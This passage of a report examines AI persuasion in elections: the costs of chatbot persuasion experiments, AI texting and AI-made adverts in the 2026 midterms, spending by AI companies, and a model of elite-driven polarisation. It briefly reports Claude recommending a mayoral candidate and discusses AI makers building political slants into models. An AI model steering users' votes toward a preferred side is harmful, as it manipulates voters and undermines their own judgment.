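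On Meta, the advert offering $1 reached 8,253 people and produced 102 conversations, or one for every 81 viewers. To spend $1,000,000 this way, a campaign would have to show the advert to about 31 million people, assuming they responded at the same rate. The limit of 57,000 voters assumes that half of all American adults see the advert. These adverts were run by a university, and people may be less willing to chat with a political party. The researchers conclude that traditional methods are still much easier to scale up.

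The price comparison is also shaky. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the adverts' effect in a survey would remain outside it. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, because field studies of campaigns tend to find very small effects. At 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbots. The 1% estimate is probably closer to the truth, since the study of American television adverts also put the cost of an extra vote above $100.

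For the chatbots, however, the researchers assumed that the whole survey effect would survive. If less than about half of it did, even the cheapest chatbot route would cost more than $100 per persuaded voter. The estimates also count people as persuaded if they came to support a policy on college fees, and changing their votes may well be harder. But the estimates are based on an experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and more persuasive models would lower the cost.

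Whatever the exact price, almost all the money went on finding people to talk to. In the unpaid Meta trial, a conversation cost $3.68, of which running the model accounted for about $0.05. A model ten times as expensive to run would have added $0.45. A small campaign can therefore afford to run a very good model but may not be able to pay to find people to talk to. A human persuader on the debaters' basic pay of £30 an hour would cost £7 for a 14-minute conversation. Custom post-training is a bigger expense. At Prolific's $2.39 a conversation, the data behind the British reward model would cost about $135,000.

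### Exposure matters more than persuasiveness

Tappin, who worked on both sets of British experiments, generalises the point in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Reach varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive content is rarely ten times as persuasive as average content. An ordinary message with a huge audience will therefore usually persuade more people than a very persuasive message with an ordinary audience.

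The evidence so far fits this argument. AI was less than three times as persuasive as ordinary online workers, while the most-viewed of the seven tweets linked to Rybar had more than 2,000 times as many views as the least-viewed. The argument is weaker when rival campaigns already reach the same voters, as the two main parties often do in a close American race, because neither can gain much from extra exposure. A more persuasive model could then decide which of them comes out ahead.

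Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, also expect AI to reinforce existing patterns of exposure more than it changes them. They argue that most people will go on consuming little political news and that lasting changes in opinion will remain hard to achieve on a large scale. In the September 2026 follow-up, only 1.9 points remained after several months, which is consistent with that view. They expect the largest political effects to come from AI making it easier for actors with few resources to produce content and monitor people, and from states that control AI development, which may build their preferred narratives into the models. A government that did so would not need to buy adverts to find an audience, because people would come to the chatbot with their own questions.

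### AI persuaders on both sides

None of these experiments directly tests whether AI persuasion from opposing sides cancels out. In the study of the 2024 American presidential election that Vargiu and Nai summarise, each participant talked to a chatbot that favoured one candidate, and support for that candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, each person heard only the side they had opposed at the start. A search found no experiment in which the same people heard AI persuaders from both sides, though one may exist.

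Subtracting one side's effect from the other's would be a guess at the net effect, because people may react differently once they have heard both. Much depends on why making many claims persuades people, and Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell which of several explanations is right. People may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, an opponent with an equally long list would remove the advantage, and one with a short list would look weak. Alternatively, a long list may work because it is more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener. A small campaign that already knew its best argument could then compete with an opponent that made many more claims. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to hear one side, the other or both, and vary how many claims each side makes.

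## Do ordinary citizens and small campaigns gain or lose ground?

A small campaign that can't afford professional canvassers can now run a more persuasive chatbot for a few cents a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals, if it becomes cheap and widely available. Richer candidates have long been able to hire better consultants. In Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026), Mark Meckler, who runs the American campaign group Convention of States Action, also expects AI to change which candidates can compete.

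AI can also help a campaign without persuading anyone. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, Zohran Mamdani, now mayor of New York, used chatbots to organise volunteers and attract social media influencers while facing establishment opposition. Candidates without volunteers would not benefit from the organising tools.

Voters may gain too, because they can question a chatbot instead of relying on the leaflets and adverts that reach them. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey by a foundation for American political consultants. In the survey, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, although only 1% considered it their most credible source.

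### AI callers and text messages

In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, began using an AI caller named Ashley to phone voters and answer their questions. Daniels lost the primary the following April. The calls weren't enough to win, but one defeat in a crowded field is weak evidence about how well they worked. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) describes Ashley and other long-shot candidates' uses of AI, some of which were publicity stunts. A stunt can get a candidate with little money free news coverage, though probably only while the technology is new.

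By 2026 several firms were selling AI text conversations to campaigns. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One firm, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had signed up roughly 50 by July 2026. Another, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. It also said that 5% to 10% of people respond. These two rates can both be right if voters received several texts each, or if many replies were too short to count as conversations.

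The best-documented case is Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election. Convos and Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million people they had identified as undecided. Over 10,000 replied, just under 1%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The figures come from Defend Our Courts, which, like Convos, has an interest in the project looking successful.

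Neither number measures how many votes the chatbot won. If every reply had led to a conversation with a lasting effect of five percentage points, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed in their cost estimates, the chatbot would have won about 500 votes, in a race that Taylor won by 20 points. Other groups also contacted voters. America Votes says its coalition of 18 organisations knocked on more than 90,000 doors, made over 220,000 phone calls and sent over a million texts and 1.1 million pieces of mail.

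Defend Our Courts was also well funded, having raised $5 million for a similar election in Pennsylvania the year before. Its chatbot sent about 110 texts for every reply. At an assumed three cents a text, each reply would cost $3.30, close to the $3.68 per conversation that researchers paid when they recruited people through Meta adverts. Texting doesn't seem to avoid the cost of finding people to talk to.

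That cost may rise as more campaigns adopt the technology. Jessica Alter, who chairs a non-profit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that campaign texts worked until campaigns overused them. Apple now filters some of them out of users' main inboxes, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. If every campaign can hold thousands of conversations at once, voters may stop answering. Little-known candidates would probably suffer most, because a voter has less reason to open a message from a stranger.

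### What money adds

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* made an early version of the opposite case. It predicted that language models would bring new actors into influence operations by cutting the cost. But it also predicted that firms that sell propaganda would gain an advantage, and those firms work for whoever can pay.

Hackenburg and colleagues raise this worry about corporations, large campaigns and states, which already spend heavily on persuasion. AI could make that spending more effective, and could also save them money by replacing the professionals they employ to write persuasive messages.

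American campaign adverts show how much it costs to reach an audience compared with using AI. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that sponsors had spent more than $137 million on them, up from less than $50,000 on AI adverts in the 2024 elections. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a higher total after the election.

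These sums estimate spending on the adverts, not the cost of the AI. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the group's staff identify adverts that use AI by looking for disclaimers, news reports and telltale images, then add up estimates of what sponsors spent on each one. The full amount counts even if AI supplied only a handshake that would otherwise have come from stock footage.

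The October figures work out at about $620,000 per advert. A small campaign might be able to make a similar video for very little, but it couldn't pay to show it that widely. The average is probably too high for AI adverts in general, because researchers and reporters are more likely to notice the ones that run most often. The $137 million spent on AI adverts was about 2% of spending on all adverts, which had passed $7 billion by the end of October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

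The widest gap in these figures is between the parties, with Republican campaigns and committees accounting for 88% of the October spending. Both parties could buy the same tools, so access doesn't explain the gap. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, thinks Republicans use AI more because their voters view it more favourably. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told Javaid that AI's environmental footprint and its effect on jobs put Democrats off. *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Schneier on Security, 2025) had predicted that one side would dominate, and that this could give it a systematic advantage if AI's promise was even partly realised.

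An advert made with AI isn't necessarily more persuasive than one made with a camera, so the 88% doesn't measure that advantage. But AI makes some attacks easier to produce. In the Texas Senate race, an advert for the Republican Ken Paxton showed a fake James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. Ridout warned that candidates may have to spend more time correcting such material and less on their own message.

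### The power of the companies that supply the models

Even if every campaign had the same model, the company that made it would still have power over all of them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could favor one side in a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A campaign would be at a disadvantage if the model wouldn't argue for its position, however much money the campaign had.

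People also ask general-purpose chatbots for voting advice, so AI companies can influence voters who never hear from a campaign's chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city councillor, in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. One answer doesn't show that a model consistently favours a candidate, but even a slight consistent preference could matter if millions of people asked the same question. Schneier on Security argues that Elon Musk has shaped the Grok models to match his own ideology, and that the Trump administration has used executive orders and federal purchasing to influence the values of AI models.

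Campaigns have begun competing to influence what chatbots say. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) describes CampSight, a tool from the progressive group Run for Something, which wanted to know what ChatGPT was saying about the 400 or so candidates it had endorsed. CampSight also recommends ways to change what models say, according to Xinhua. The Center for Campaign Innovation has published research on which sources the models cite. Services like these may help small campaigns, but chatbots have few sources to cite on candidates who get little news coverage.

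AI companies and their investors also spend directly on elections. The largest group in the news reports cited here is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates). Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group says it has raised more than $125 million, according to Particle News, which also reports that Meta has put $110 million into its own political committees. NBC News reported that Anthropic was funding a rival effort.

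Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June 2026, had co-sponsored a state law requiring AI companies to report safety incidents. WYSU (2026) reported that AI and tech groups spent more than $29 million for and against Bores, of which Leading the Future reportedly accounted for $8 million. The opposing spending might cancel out in a race like this, but AI companies and investors would still have paid for much of the debate on both sides. Voters may not notice, because NBC News found that the groups' early adverts never mentioned AI.

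Davis Vanguard reported that only one of 20 candidates with funding connected to AI interests lost in the Texas and North Carolina primaries. This is weak evidence that the funding helped them win, because donors often back candidates who are likely to win anyway. None of these accounts alleges that a company has made its chatbot favour the candidates it funds.

### What would powerful groups do with cheap persuasion?

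*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out what kind of public opinion a governing elite would want to create. The public is divided between two policies, and the elite can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it. In each period, chance determines which policy the elite prefers. Getting that policy is worth H to the elite. Shifting public support by x costs c(x), which rises increasingly fast as the shift grows.

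In the last period, the largest shift worth paying for is Δ, where c(Δ) = H. For example, with the invented values H = 1 and c(x) = 25x², Δ is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If 65% of the public supports the policy the elite opposes, lowering support to 50% costs 0.56, which is less than H, so the elite pays. If 75% supports it, the shift would cost 1.56, which is more than H, so the elite accepts defeat.

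An elite that may later want the opposite policy benefits from an evenly divided public, because a small shift in opinion is then enough to change the outcome. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that cheaper persuasion makes it move opinion towards one faster. In this model, "polarisation" means an even division of opinion, with or without hostility between the two halves. An outside observer could mistake an even split arranged by one elite for the result of rival campaigns cancelling each other out.

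The result is less certain when two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power. An evenly divided public also costs the rival little to win back, so the elite in power may prefer a majority too large to overturn. In the example above, 70% support would be enough. But if the cost falls to 4x², Δ rises to 0.5 and almost no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, opinion moves towards an even split when persuasion costs very little, but higher costs can keep it lopsided.

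Both elites have the same costs in Kunievsky's model, so it doesn't cover unequal access, but changing the example gives a rough idea of what might happen. Suppose one elite's costs are 4x² and the other's are 25x². The first could build a 70% majority that the second couldn't afford to overturn, and could overturn almost any majority the second built. Ordinary citizens would do no better, because in the model they have no campaigns of their own and can't respond to the elites' campaigns.

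### Whom do the rules bind?

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, ban political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's ban was similarly broad until September 2025, when the company narrowed it to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters.

An AI company's ban on campaigning mainly restrains people who intend to follow it. An honest candidate for a town council has to keep ChatGPT out of the campaign or find another supplier. A well-funded campaign can hire engineers to run an open-weight model. A state operator can also run one, lie about the purpose of a request, or open a new account after losing one. When ChatGPT refused to help plan the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the operators went ahead without it. Bans on deception are better targeted because they don't restrict honest campaigns, and enforcing them can stop a covert network before it builds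 an audience.

Disclosure laws have a similar weakness. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are texting with a virtual assistant. No federal law requires a label on AI adverts, and *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) describes a patchwork of state laws that leaves many of them unlabelled. More than 70% of the AI videos in Wesleyan's October count had no disclaimer. A foreign operation posing as a local voter won't label its messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their persuasive effect.

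Rules meant to stop deceptive AI phone calls can also restrict honest campaigns. In January 2024, calls using an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. The Federal Communications Commission responded by applying its robocall restrictions to AI voices, so campaigns generally need a person's consent before calling with one. This protects voters, but it also limits callers like Ashley, which told people it was an AI.

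Government agencies can investigate covert operations that ignore all these rules, but the United States cut back this work before the midterms. In 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the federal cybersecurity agency stopped funding a network through which election offices shared warnings. These cuts preceded the weaker cooperation between federal and state officials that DiMolfetta reported. The cuts probably hurt small campaigns and county election offices most, since a large campaign can pay a private firm to trace a fake video. Restoring the work would help, but critics accuse such units of policing Americans' speech, and the attorney general cited the risk of "weaponization" when disbanding the FBI task force.

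The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, wants policymakers to curb chatbots' tendency to create election disinformation. It found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok didn't refuse requests for images based on familiar conspiracy theories, such as election workers stuffing ballot boxes, Xinhua reported. Stricter refusals would stop casual users but not anyone running an open-weight model. Laws limiting such images could also restrict satire. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes as a violation of free speech.

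Social media platforms could instead require proof that a real person is behind each account, an option that *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* discussed. Unlike a ban on campaigning, this would burden an operator with 300 fake influencers more than a candidate with one real account. The main objection is that dissidents often need anonymity. If a platform knew the identity of every Chinese critic of the government, the Chinese police would want that information.

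None of these measures gives a small campaign a larger audience. Limits on campaign spending could narrow the gap. Britain has them, but the US Supreme Court has generally treated them as unconstitutional since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976. New York City gives candidates who agree to a spending cap up to eight dollars of public money for each dollar of small local donations, and Mamdani's campaign used the program. Opponents object that taxpayers have to fund candidates they dislike. The cap doesn't apply to super PACs, which can outspend the candidates.
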